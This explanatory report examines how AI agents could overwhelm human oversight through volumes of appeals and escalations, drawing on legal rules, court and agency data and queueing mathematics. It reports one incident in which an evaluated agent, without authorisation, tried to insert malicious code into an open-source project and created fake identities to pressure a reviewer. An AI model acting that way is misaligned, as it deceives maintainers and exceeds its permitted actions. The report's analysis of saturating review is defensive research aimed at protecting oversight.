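# Appeal flooding and review exhaustion: how AI agents could overwhelm human oversight by volume, and how review can be protected

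## Appeals, audits and escalations among AI agents

Appeal flooding is a surge of requests for review that strains the people who have to answer them. Review exhaustion follows when those people have too little time to read each request carefully, so cases wait, go unread or get only a glance. AI agents make both more likely because they can write and file an appeal within seconds and at almost no cost, while human reviewers work no faster than before. There is little direct evidence of agents doing this on their own, and much of what researchers know comes from courts, public agencies, dispute systems run by software, and simulations.

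### Agents and their operators

An AI agent combines a large language model with software that lets the model act. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the core of such a system as a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out with the agent's tools, and the result returns to the model as input for planning the next step. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) uses a looser definition that covers any system with a language model, some autonomy and access to tools, including consumer chatbots that search the web. The looser definition is more useful for appeals, because a chatbot that can fill in a form can file a grievance.

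An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. One operator may run a single agent or thousands. To have any effect, a penalty on software has to fall on a person or organisation, usually the operator. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents write together, a misbehaving agent can lose privileges or be quarantined. At higher levels of sanction, the protocol notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, fix the fault and restart it. Because some agents keep no memory between sessions, the protocol lets operators look up their agents' standing, and operators who fail to check cannot plead ignorance.

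Where one organisation runs every agent, it can settle a conflict between two of them by changing its own settings. Reid and colleagues contrast this with environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and with the open internet, which no central authority governs. In these environments, no operator can inspect or correct all the agents its own agent deals with, so some proposals have the agents do some of the policing. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent reports any breach it sees another agent commit. Once someone has verified the breach, each agent that deals with the offender reduces the offender's standing in proportion to the breach, and restores it after the offender has made amends. The scheme attributes every agent's conduct to a legal person.

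Checks of this kind will sometimes flag well-behaved agents, and because every counterparty reacts to a finding, one mistake can lose an agent most of its business. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a program called the Guardian that compares each agent's behaviour with its own past behaviour and freezes the agent when the two differ too much. They claim a false-alarm rate of 2.28 per cent, which is what a cut-off of two standard deviations yields if the scores follow a normal distribution. At that rate, scoring 1,000 well-behaved agents once would wrongly freeze about 23 of them. Their operators probably hold logs that would clear them, and an appeal lets the operators submit those logs.

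### Three routes to a human reviewer

In an appeal, an affected party asks someone with the power to change a decision to reconsider it. The appeal may come from the operator, an agent filing on the operator's behalf, or an outsider hurt by the decision.

The system starts an escalation itself, without waiting for a request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as interrupting the agent, sending the pending decision to a higher authority (a person, an agent with wider powers or an outside process) and suspending the agent until an answer arrives. A typical trigger is a plan whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, the approval gate. Rules that forbid an action apply first, then rules that permit one, and a human decides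 anything that neither set covers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has five permission settings of this kind, ranging from one that prompts the user about everything dangerous to one with no gates.

In an audit, the overseer chooses what to check. Human adjudicators in AgentCity, for example, can go through the logs of agents' work on their own initiative. They have to be selective because they cannot read everything. Ruan and Zhang give the example of a job that runs on 50 small programs, each linked to three others on average. An auditor who spends five minutes on each of the 150 links needs 12.5 hours. Twenty such jobs running at once would take 250 hours.

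Published designs do not always use these terms as this report does. AgentCity includes a "Codification Audit", in which a human must approve the program code behind every high-risk job before it goes live. In this report's terms, that check is an escalation, because a rule selects the cases rather than the overseer. A single case can also go through all three processes. For example, an automated check might freeze an agent and escalate the freeze to a reviewer, who upholds it. The operator might then appeal the ruling, and some months later an overseer might audit it by drawing the file at random and checking whether the reviewer was right.

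How easily a review route can be flooded depends on who controls the number of cases. An overseer with ten hours for audits schedules ten hours of audits. The owner of an approval gate who gets too many prompts can expand the list of actions allowed without approval and accept the added risk. The number of appeals depends on how many parties feel wronged or find it worthwhile to claim that they do, and the reviewing body learns that number only when the appeals arrive. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the system-level failures that concern them. Of these routes, appeals give the parties under oversight the most direct way to cause that failure.

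### What appeals are for

The main reason to keep appeals despite this risk, rather than rely on audits alone, is that the losing party often knows something the first decision-maker did not and has every reason to bring it forward. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) gives an invented example. A bank's compliance agent holds back a payment of €340,000 to a Brazilian commodity trader because a database contains an unfavourable press report from 2023. The trader's lawyers complain that their client has since fixed the problem. A panel of three people, with 72 hours to decide, retrieves the agent's recorded reasoning and finds that it followed its instructions exactly. Those instructions count any such report from the previous 36 months, whether or not the problem persists. The panel releases the payment and recommends an exception for remedied cases, which the bank adopts.

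An audit of that agent against its own rule would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the rule, and the trader held the fact that exposed it. The case also depends on a good record. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decentralised infrastructure for agent economies, points out that reconstructing a decision requires the original inputs in tamper-proof form, the version of the procedure in force at the time and the evidence behind the outcome. Without these, a reviewer can only weigh one party's account against another's.

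The possibility of an appeal also affects decisions that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that it discourages adjudicators from making decisions that stray too far from what is socially desirable. To the extent that adjudicators foresee appeals and decide in ways that avoid them, the public gets better decisions without paying for the appeals.

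Shavell's argument was about human adjudicators and applies only partly to automated ones. A fixed rule cannot anticipate a reversal, so the prospect of one can only influence the people who write the rule, as in Ruan's example. It is less clear whether that prospect influences language models that make first-level decisions. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats it as unknown whether an agent even changes its later conduct when another agent signals disapproval, which is a simpler question. It is more plausible that the operators of checking agents will tune them more carefully if reversals lose them money or damage their reputation. But an operator who expects appeals against its checking agent to sit unread for weeks has little reason to take care, and this harms every decision the agent makes, including those nobody would have contested.

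### Two designs that include a court

AgentCity and the scheme in Ruan's working paper are proposals that copy the separation of powers from constitutional government and give the judicial role to humans. Both come from the NetX Foundation and Ruan worked on both, so they count as two versions of one idea.

In AgentCity, agents legislate by proposing how to divide up work, debating the proposals and voting. The result becomes a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that runs exactly as written. Ordinary software then executes the work within those contracts. Humans adjudicate through an Override Panel of at least five members, which can freeze or unfreeze operations, order sanctions and amend the basic rules. Every agent, tool and sub-agent inherits a link to a human owner from its creator, and that owner bears any penalty, which can be a forfeited stake, a lower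 reputation or a frozen agent.

Cases reach the panel through escalations and audits. Escalations come from the Guardian's alerts and from a detector that flags agents whose votes look too much alike, while audits come from the adjudicators' own reading of the logs. Contested work can also go to a human for verification. Ruan and Zhang's accountability process has six stages, from registering owners to recycling fees, but none is a hearing that an owner can request to contest a freeze.

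The design's safeguards against overload are also not suited to a flood of disputes. A proposal for new rules needs five sponsors, which keeps out nuisance proposals but does not limit complaints. The threat model leaves out deliberate attempts to overwhelm the infrastructure and relies on the underlying blockchain to resist them. If the panel fails to act, automatic freezes still stop suspect agents without any human decision. This default is cautious, but unfreezing is one of the panel's powers, so a blameless agent would presumably stay frozen for as long as the panel was behind with its work.

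The evidence so far does not help us judge how long that might be. Ruan and Zhang planned experiments with 50 to 1,000 agents and published the design before they had results. They simulate human adjudicators with fixed decision rules, which they acknowledge makes the adjudicators more consistent than real ones would be. The rules are also not limited by working hours, so even favourable results would reveal little about the capacity of a human panel.

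Ruan's working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, proposes a court called the Judicial DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, runs its membership and voting through programs on a blockchain. A complainant with standing would pay a fee to file a case, which would then go through evidence, juror selection, deliberation and a verdict, followed by a period for appeal. Ruan provisionally sets the filing fee at 10 units of the project's own token, warning that a fee of 1 would invite spam and overload the court, while a fee of 50 would keep people with real complaints away. He based these ranges on a descriptive comparison with other blockchain economies and intends to replace them with calculated ones. He describes the court as still conceptual, with the fee, the rules on standing and the grounds for appeal still to be specified, and nobody has yet shown that the fee would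 deter floods of filings.

*Accord* (2026), an arbitration protocol for the Solana blockchain, lets anyone appeal a ruling by paying a fee, a bond and a bounty. A new panel then hears the case, with 2*N* + 1 jurors if the previous panel had *N*. If three jurors made the original ruling, seven hear the first appeal and fifteen the second. The larger panels presumably make a wrong final ruling less likely, but each further appeal needs more than twice as many jurors as the one before it.

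### A running example

A hypothetical platform can help quantify the problem. It hosts 2,000 agents run by 40 operators, an average of 50 each. Real platforms can be much larger. Ruan cites an analysis of Moltbook, a social platform for agents, that found more than 770,000 registered agents, roughly 90,700 of them active over three weeks.

On the invented platform, automated checks block or penalise agents that appear to break the rules, and any agent may appeal to a human. Four reviewers each have six productive hours a day and spend ten minutes on an appeal, so each can decide 36 a day and the team can decide 144. On a normal day 100 appeals arrive. They take about 17 of the team's 24 hours, which leaves about seven for hard cases or extra appeals.

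One day, every agent on the platform appeals once.

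## What counts as flooding, and what has been observed

Two thousand appeals at ten minutes each would take 333 hours to read, or about fourteen days' work for the platform's four reviewers. This clearly strains them. It is less clear whether the agents have done anything wrong, or whether the platform may leave some appeals unread. The answers depend partly on why 2,000 agents filed on the same day.

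### More filings, or more work in each

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. The flooding is quantitative when more requests arrive and qualitative when each request becomes more complex. An agent that finds benefits its user had never heard of adds requests, while an agent that drafts the user's complaint tends to make the complaint longer. Some surges are both quantitative and qualitative, for instance when models that invent facts produce many long, mistaken applications.

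Either kind can produce the same load, since load is the number of filings times the reviewer time each one takes. One hundred appeals that need 200 minutes each take the platform's reviewers about 333 hours, as do 2,000 appeals that need 10 minutes each. A cap on the number of filings can hold back a quantitative flood, but it does nothing about appeals that each take twenty times as long to review.

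Where agents file all the appeals, as on the invented platform, there is little need to prove that agents caused a surge. The rest of the definition requires only that the surge strain the reviewers, and several other things fit that description or come close.

One is a wave of bad decisions. Suppose a faulty update makes the platform's checks block 600 blameless agents in one morning, and all 600 appeal. The reviewers now have 100 hours of work and 24 hours to do it in, but the agents are using the appeal system as intended. Appeals have risen because more decisions are worth contesting, and the remedy is to repair the checks. The surges that concern Schmitz and colleagues happen because appeals have become easier to file. A platform can tell which has happened by comparing the number of appeals with the number of blocks and penalties. After the faulty update both rise together, whereas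 easier filing raises the share of decisions that somebody appeals.

A surge can also be legitimate when it happens because filing has become easier. Confusing rules, forms that take hours and unpleasant dealings with officials deter people with good claims as well as people without them. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting municipal services that led to a 33 per cent increase in reports. Presumably many of the extra reports concerned real problems that residents had not bothered to report before. "Flooding" therefore describes the effect on reviewers and doesn't imply that the people filing are to blame, since many or most of their appeals may be well founded.

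Appeal flooding differs from a denial-of-service attack, which sends a machine more traffic than it can process. Those requests need no content, because the server uses resources on every connection. Appeals exhaust human reviewers only if they look worth reading, since a platform can discard blank forms automatically. It can't do this with 10,000 plausible appeals, because any of them might describe a real mistake.

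Vexatious litigation, by contrast, is a pattern in one person's conduct, and a flood can occur without it. Law360, a legal news service, describes vexatious litigants as people who file several meritless or harassing lawsuits within a short period. They are entitled to file any single claim, but the total number causes harm. Schmitz and colleagues point out that the trouble and expense of filing have so far kept such people rare enough for courts to handle them case by case, and that agents could make them much more common.

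### Four hard cases

One agent on the platform could have 1,000 well-founded appeals, perhaps because an automated check misread a rule and withheld 1,000 small payments. Reading them all would take 167 hours, or seven working days for the whole team, while other appellants wait. This is a flood in terms of load, but only the platform has made a mistake, and a rule against volume would deny a remedy to the party the platform has wronged most often. The appeals also probably share a cause, so a reviewer who finds it in the first few may be able to settle the rest together.

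If 1,000 agents each file one weak appeal, the load is again 167 hours, but the review accomplishes much less. A rule against repeat filing catches none of these agents because each has filed only once. If each operator runs 50 agents, however, counting by operator shows that all 1,000 appeals come from only 20 operators. Fifty weak appeals from one operator in one day look more like a policy than a coincidence. The policy may still be innocent, since the operator may have told its agents to contest any penalty they believe is wrong without considering how often they would believe that.

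A faulty retry loop can flood a review system without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent files an appeal, a network fault blocks the confirmation, and the agent's software tries again every ten seconds. After eight hours it has filed 2,880 appeals about one decision. If they are identical, a simple comparison removes all but one, leaving ten minutes of review. If a language model writes a new appeal each time, no two texts match, and reviewers may read dozens before anyone notices the fault. Either way, the platform has to stop the agent. It would be wrong to punish the operator for malice, although charging it for carelessness might be fair.

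The last case is a single appeal of 4,000 pages. This length is realistic, since Schmitz and colleagues report that some letters to German social courts were even longer. At two minutes a page, a reviewer needs 133 hours to read it, as much time as 800 ordinary appeals take. The appeal is one filing from one appellant, and it may contain a good argument thousands of pages in.

Load is a more practical test for flooding than intent or merit, because a platform can estimate it at once by counting filings and pages. Intent is a poor test because an unintended retry loop can take up as much of reviewers' time as a deliberate attack. It is also hard to establish, since the operator's instructions may be innocent and the agent's account of its reasons may be unreliable. Judging merit requires reading each appeal, which reviewers lack the time to do.

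The objection to measuring flooding by load is that the reviewing body controls its own capacity. If the platform cut its team from four reviewers to two, it could decide only 72 appeals a day, and an ordinary day's 100 appeals would look like a flood. A body that could refuse appeals merely because it was overloaded would have a reason to stay overloaded. This is a real concern in public administration, where some governments tolerate or even deliberately maintain burdens that keep people from claiming, according to Schmitz and colleagues.

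It seems best for a review body to use its load to decide when to take general measures, such as grouping similar appeals or changing the order in which it reads them. Denying a particular appellant a hearing should also require a reason specific to the appeal or the appellant's behavior. The body should consider merit and intent in this second decision, when there are fewer appellants and it has time to look into both.

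### Where the law draws the line

British freedom-of-information law allows public bodies to refuse vexatious requests. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*, the regulator's guidance focuses on a request's burden, motive and value, which correspond closely to load, intent and merit. The guidance does not focus on how the requester produced the text, so using a language model should not by itself count against anyone.

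The EU's Digital Services Act focuses mainly on whether complaints have merit. It requires online platforms, except those run by small firms, to let users complain electronically and free of charge about decisions such as the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. Users have at least six months to complain. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's answers, which may not rely solely on automated means. Complaints that take little effort to file threaten this guarantee of a free channel with human involvement.

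Article 23 contains the safeguard. A platform must suspend, for a reasonable period and after a warning, its handling of complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. In deciding whether to do so, it has to consider at least four things:

- how many manifestly unfounded complaints the person submitted in a given period
- what proportion of the person's submissions they made up
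- how serious the misuse and its consequences were
- what the person intended, where the platform can identify it

The second item protects heavy users. Thirty manifestly unfounded complaints out of 32 suggest misuse, but 30 out of 1,000 suggest a busy complainant who is occasionally wrong. Platforms must also explain their policy with examples in their terms and conditions and publish the number of suspensions, which can help outsiders notice a platform that suspends too readily.

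If the invented platform followed Article 23, most of the hard cases would fall outside it. The agent with 1,000 appeals could not be suspended if the appeals were founded. The 4,000-page appeal is a single filing, so it doesn't count as frequent filing. The retry loop repeats one appeal that may well be founded. A suspension might be possible for the 1,000 weak appeals, but only if the platform treated the operators as the complainants and the appeals were manifestly unfounded. Because Article 23 deals with abusive complainants, a platform overwhelmed by honest ones needs some other protection.

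Data protection law comes closer to a test of load. Under *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation what data it holds about them, and the organisation must normally answer free of charge. Article 12(5) lets the organisation charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act if requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive, in particular because of their repetitive character". Because the two grounds are joined by "or", a request can be excessive even if nothing is wrong with its substance.

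The Court of Justice of the European Union has considered how far such an exception extends. In one case, a complainant had sent Austria's data protection authority 77 similar complaints about different organisations within 20 months, and had regularly telephoned with further requests. Article 57(4) gives regulators the same exception in the same words. The National Law Review reports that the Court treated complaints to a regulator as requests under it, so the case is closer to an appeal than an ordinary request for data would be. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the outcome was that the number of requests alone is not enough to justify using the exception.

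A later case concerned Brillen Rottler, a company facing an access request from a man who sought €1,000 in damages. The company said he engineered infringements so that he could claim damages. As Mondaq reports, the Court held that "excessive" has both qualitative and quantitative characteristics, and that an organisation may be able to refuse even a person's first request if it can prove abuse. Together, the two rulings limit how far a flooded body can rely on the number of filings, since even 77 complaints may not be excessive and a single request may be.

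The United Kingdom has kept its own version of these rules. *When can we consider a SAR to be manifestly unfounded or excessive?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, stresses that the threshold is high and tells organisations to show a pattern of unreasonably repetitive or malicious conduct. The GDPR itself places the burden of proof on the organisation. This sensibly protects someone who asks once in good faith, but if the platform had to justify 2,000 refusals one by one, refusing might take as long as reading.

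Courts can go further against individuals. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, drawing on reporting by the New York Times, describes a Minnesota man who sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge after a divorce. A federal court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month. Three months later he submitted a new complaint, written with help from ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 additional filings. The court had to read, catalogue and docket each one. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the second complaint in 14 pages and warned that the court would have anything else the man sent "shredded without any additional notice".

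An order of this sort saves reading time because it applies to the person, so nobody has to assess their next filing. This also makes it severe, since that filing might have merit. The order works only while the court can recognise the person who files, and it comes after the court has already done the reading that justifies it.

Most of these tests assume that an unfounded filing is easy to recognize, and language models weaken that assumption. A filing is "manifestly" unfounded if its failings show without much study, and clumsy writing and obvious confusion often helped courts and agencies see them. Judge Wilson, of a Washington state court, told Law360 about a document, probably written by a chatbot, that accurately cited and explained law that had nothing to do with the case. A reader has to understand the dispute to see this problem, so the filing is unfounded but not manifestly unfounded.

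### Surges in public services

Schmitz and colleagues also surveyed 12 countries to find where such surges may already be happening, covering the same 13 areas of government in each, from benefits and tax to freedom of information. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 candidate services. To enter the dataset, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make filing easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from the government body or a reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. Models gathered and reviewed the material over several rounds, and a human reviewer made the final decision on each case. The resulting dataset contains 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions.

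Of the 84 cases, they classed 76 as qualitative flooding and 50 as quantitative, with 42 in both groups. So in 34 cases the filings became more complex without becoming more numerous, and the reverse happened in only eight. An agency that monitored only the number of filings would have missed the 34.

Legal services account for the most cases (19), followed by complaints to regulators (10) and benefits (9). The caseload of some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, rose by 55 per cent in 2025, and the courts attributed the rise largely to AI-generated claims. More claimants there now respond when an agency denies them something valuable, because it has become easy to do so, but there is no evidence that they are more likely to succeed.

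Most of the people behind these surges appear to act in good faith. Exceptions include attempts to obtain Brazilian disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and a few organised campaigns of mass information requests or challenges to American voter rolls. The effects so far are moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets, but nothing worse than governments faced in earlier mass-comment campaigns. Governments responded in just over half the cases, some by using AI tools themselves and others by adding obstacles such as fees.

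In 87 per cent of the cases, the surge came from people using language models to produce legally sophisticated text cheaply, then handling the rest of the process by hand. The survey found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites and filing on their own. That fits the technology available for most of the period, when drafting was easier to automate than navigating a website. It may also reflect what officials can notice. A 60-page letter in flawless legal prose stands out when its sender used to write half a page, but a short online form that an agent has filled in correctly looks like any other. The absence of agent filings from the dataset is therefore only weak evidence that they do not happen.

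The survey cannot establish that AI caused any of these surges, and Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that it does. Only 25 of the cases come with figures for volume over time, and some of the series they plot start to climb before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They argue that anyone with a different explanation has to assume that officials and observers in many countries and services made the same mistake independently. This is a reasonable argument that the effect is real, but a weaker guide to its size, because officials read the same news as everyone else and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog that might have other causes. However, the survey probably also excluded many real cases, because it required a public statement about AI.

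### Self-represented litigants in US federal courts

Courts keep better records than most agencies. In the working paper *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in the US federal courts since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. For years, at least one party had no lawyer in about 11 per cent of these cases. The share was 11.4 per cent in the 2023 fiscal year, then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025. Nearly all the growth came from people bringing lawsuits rather than defending against them.

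The work within each case grew as well. Shah and Levy matched their cases to 46 million docket entries, which are the motions, responses, orders and other items a court records as a case proceeds. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 per cent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before capable language models arrived. The average number of entries per case rose by 38 per cent, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have risen by roughly 87 per cent (2.58 / 1.38 = 1.87). The courts were experiencing both kinds of surge at once, and the increase in cases contributed more. Entries also rose in cases where both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case, which suggests that lawyers were using the same tools.

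Shah and Levy divided the cases by how common self-representation was before 2023. The surge is concentrated in types of case where it was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and where much of the work is setting out a story in a well-organised document. The share barely moved in the other group, which includes patents and product liability. That group also includes most petitions to review another body's decision, such as the refusal of a disability benefit. These petitions are the closest thing in the data to appeals, so the headline figures may overstate how much language models have increased appeals so far, though the group is too mixed to be sure.

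The results offer little evidence that easier filing attracts hopeless cases. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 per cent before and 63 per cent after. Settlements rose from roughly 20 to 23 per cent, outright losses fell from 19 to 13 per cent, and outright wins stayed below 1 per cent. Cases took no longer to finish. If the new filers had much weaker claims than earlier filers, the dismissal rate should have risen more. Outcomes are an imperfect measure of merit, however, because they also depend on how carefully judges have time to read each file, and the number of judges has hardly changed.

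Unchanged durations also leave some doubt about how much strain there is, and individual judges disagree about it. Renée Marie Bumb, chief judge of the federal district of New Jersey, told Law360 that resolving these claims takes an extraordinary amount of time, while the number of judges and staff does not increase. Judge Wilson said that a litigant who might once have filed one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes. In Washington, D.C., self-represented filings have doubled since 2019, yet the chief judge, James Boasberg, has noticed no significant increase on his own docket. He finds the filings more coherent than they used to be, though longer and sometimes more convoluted.

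Shah and Levy argue that the rise is hard to explain without AI, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. For more direct evidence, they ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023. The share flagged then rose every year, from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026. The sample leans towards complaints by lawyers, so it does not show how many self-represented litigants use AI.

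Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that AI explains the rise in self-representation. It dates the start of the upward trend to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and points to rising household debt and to federal agencies' retreat from enforcement in 2025, which left more people to sue for themselves. It adds that the self-represented share also rose after the financial crisis, from 10 to 14 per cent between 2008 and 2012, without AI. It also objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for the detector did not cover legal text, and that such tools tend to flag writing by non-native English speakers.

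The objection about false alarms is the weaker part of this critique, since a fairly good test on legal text produced only one flag among 800 earlier complaints. The economic argument is harder to dismiss. Shah and Levy note that in all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual count from 2005 to 2022. That rules out a local cause, but not debt or federal policy, which are also national. In their data, the self-represented share was flat until 2023 and rose most steeply over the next two years, when both AI use and economic pressure were increasing. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, finds a similar jump, from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent, that persists after adjustments for trend and other factors. The rise is therefore well established, but how much of it is due to AI remains open.

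The cause of a surge matters less to a reviewing body than to the academic debate, because the body has to read the filings whoever or whatever wrote them. But the cause matters a good deal for predicting whether the surge will last. A surge caused by household debt should subside when the economy improves, but there is no obvious reason to expect that of a surge caused by easier drafting.

Some courts' lists of vexatious litigants have been growing at the same time. According to Law360, California had already added more than twice as many people in 2026 as in all of 2022, and in Texas the number had nearly tripled. Florida's had increased tenfold, but the state widened its definition of a vexatious litigant in 2025, which probably explains at least part of the increase. The California and Texas figures also depend on judges' decisions to list people, and a judge with a crowded docket may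 be quicker to list someone.

### Agents acting unprompted

In all these surges, as far as anyone can tell, a person used a model to ask for something they wanted. There is much less evidence of agents pressuring reviewers without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent in one of its cyber-security evaluations had, without authorisation, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to help get the code approved. The agent put pressure on a reviewer, but this was not appeal flooding, because it relied on deception instead of volume and was not asking the project's maintainer to reconsider a decision.

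## How volume exhausts human review

Whatever causes a surge, it does its damage by using up reviewers' time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for proper review as an inequality:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Review is exhausted when load exceeds capacity, or *V* × *L* > *C*, where *V* is the number of filings in a period, *L* is the reviewer time that one filing needs at the required depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available.

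On a normal day the invented platform meets this condition, with a load of 1,000 minutes against a capacity of 1,440. If all 2,000 agents start to appeal once a day, the load rises to 20,000 minutes. The platform then has to let appeals wait longer or review each one less thoroughly.

Suppose the team keeps reviewing each appeal in the same depth. Reviewers decide 144 appeals a day and the other 1,856 join the queue. After five days, 9,280 appeals are waiting, which would take 64 working days to review. Even if the flood lasts only one day and arrivals then fall back to 100 a day, the team can decide only 44 old appeals a day and needs about 42 working days to clear the backlog.

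If the platform instead keeps the queue from growing, reviewers have 1,440 minutes for 2,000 appeals, or 43 seconds each. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a reviewer can read roughly 170 words in that time and has none left to open a log. Two minutes per appeal is still too short for a proper review, and the queue would grow by 1,280 a day because reviewers could decide only 720.

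Shallow reading may not show up in a platform's figures the way a backlog does, because an overloaded institution can keep approving cases and reporting its usual throughput, as Naito points out. A platform that outsiders judge by its waiting times therefore has a reason to read cases less carefully.

### Why delays grow before capacity runs out

Under Little's law, the average number of cases in a stable queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. The wait is therefore roughly the backlog divided by the number of decisions per day. With 1,856 appeals ahead of it and 144 decisions a day, a new appeal waits about 13 working days. If all appeals take equally long to read, changing their order affects who waits but not the average wait.

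Delays also build up while the team still has spare time. Appeals arrive unevenly, and reviewers cannot save the idle hours of a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. The simplest queueing model treats the whole team as one fast reviewer, with appeals arriving at random and reading times varying at random around their average. The average time from filing to decision is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

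with capacity and arrivals both measured in appeals per day. For the platform, with a capacity of 144 and a six-hour working day, the formula gives these results:

| Appeals per day | Share of capacity | Average working time from filing to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 per cent | 8 minutes |
| 130 | 90 per cent | 26 minutes |
| 140 | 97 per cent | 90 minutes |
| 143 | 99 per cent | 6 hours |

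Going from 100 appeals a day to 130 adds about 18 minutes to the wait, while going from 140 to 143 adds four and a half hours. At 144 the formula gives no finite wait, because the team never has enough spare time to recover from a busy spell.

The figure of eight minutes is too low, since a real reviewer needs ten minutes just to read an appeal, but this error matters less as the load rises. The model's assumption that appeals arrive independently is a more serious problem. Agents that share a model or received the same faulty update are likely to file appeals at the same time, which makes queues longer. A platform that monitors only its delays will get little warning of exhaustion, so it should also monitor how much of its capacity it is using.

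### When load compounds

Naito's Proposition 1 shows that hiring more reviewers eventually fails to keep up if the review load grows by a constant percentage each year while review capacity grows by a constant amount.

Let load start at *W*₀ and grow at a yearly rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is *W*₀(1 + *g*)ᵗ. Let capacity start at *C*₀ and grow each year by a fixed share *a* of its starting level, so that it becomes *C*₀(1 + *at*). The starting slack is *s* = *C*₀/*W*₀, which is greater than 1. Load catches up with capacity when

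(1 + *g*)ᵗ = *s*(1 + *at*)

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

*t* = [ln *s* + ln(1 + *at*)] / ln(1 + *g*)

Review load that compounds always overtakes review capacity that grows linearly, so the crossing time is finite. Slowing the growth of load delays the crossing most, because the growth rate is in the formula's denominator, while starting slack and hiring appear only inside logarithms, which grow slowly.

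The platform's slack is 1.44. If load grows by 30 per cent a year and the platform hires nobody, load passes capacity after 1.4 years. If the platform adds one reviewer a year, load stays within capacity for about four years, when eight reviewers face about 290 appeals a day. The following year, the platform would need two or three new reviewers instead of one.

If load grows by 30 per cent a year and there is no further hiring, doubling capacity at the start adds 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3) before reviewers fall behind. Doubling it again adds another 2.6 years but takes eight extra reviewers instead of four. Naito calculates that even a permanent 95 per cent cut in load adds only 11.4 years. Lowering the growth rate has a more lasting effect, since a fall from 30 to 15 per cent a year nearly doubles the time left. Naito therefore wants institutions to limit what enters review, partly by charging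 for filings that take long to read.

The algebra is simple and correct, but the inputs are assumptions, as Naito acknowledges. The simulations draw yearly growth in volume from 10 to 27 per cent and growth in reading time per item from 10 to 40 per cent, and Naito has no direct evidence for the reading times. In the median simulation, institutions that only add reviewers run out of capacity in year five, even though they start out using no more than half of it.

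The evidence on volume is also hard to turn into yearly rates. Naito cites a study of preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 per cent, but that is a one-time jump for each author. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. A jump of this size can overwhelm an office, but it doesn't show that applications will keep compounding.

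Appeals may also have a ceiling. If each of the platform's agents receives at most one contestable decision a day, appeals can't exceed 2,000 a day unless operators add agents or file repeatedly. Growing at 30 per cent a year, appeals would take more than 11 years to rise from 100 a day to 2,000. Without hiring, however, the load would exceed review capacity about ten years before appeals reached that ceiling, so volume could exhaust the reviewers even if growth eventually stopped.

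### Whether capacity can compound too

If review capacity also compounds, load overtakes it only by growing faster. To keep up with 30 per cent growth by hiring alone, the platform would need 55 reviewers after ten years. A company whose income grows with the number of agents might be able to afford this, but a court with a fixed number of judges could not keep up this way.

Giving reviewers AI assistance is a more promising way to make capacity compound. If software summarises the record, finds the relevant logs and drafts a ruling, a ten-minute appeal might take five. Naito counts this as a one-off gain, which 30 per cent annual growth would again cancel in 2.6 years. To keep pace, assistance would have to cut the reviewer's time per appeal by 23 per cent every year. Ten minutes would shrink to 2.7 minutes after five years and to about 44 seconds after ten, nearly the same as in the flood,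 and the reviewer would then only be signing the software's ruling.

Naito argues that this doesn't solve the problem. An AI checker makes mistakes, so someone has to check it, and if a person is responsible for the result, the chain of checks ends with a human whose time is limited. Better accuracy may not reduce the harm either. If applications triple and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

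An overseer can learn how often an AI reviewer is wrong without repeating all its work. A random sample of 400 rulings is enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points, whether the AI has made 2,000 rulings or two million. The argument about checking the checker is therefore too strong as it stands, because the human work of checking doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of appeals.

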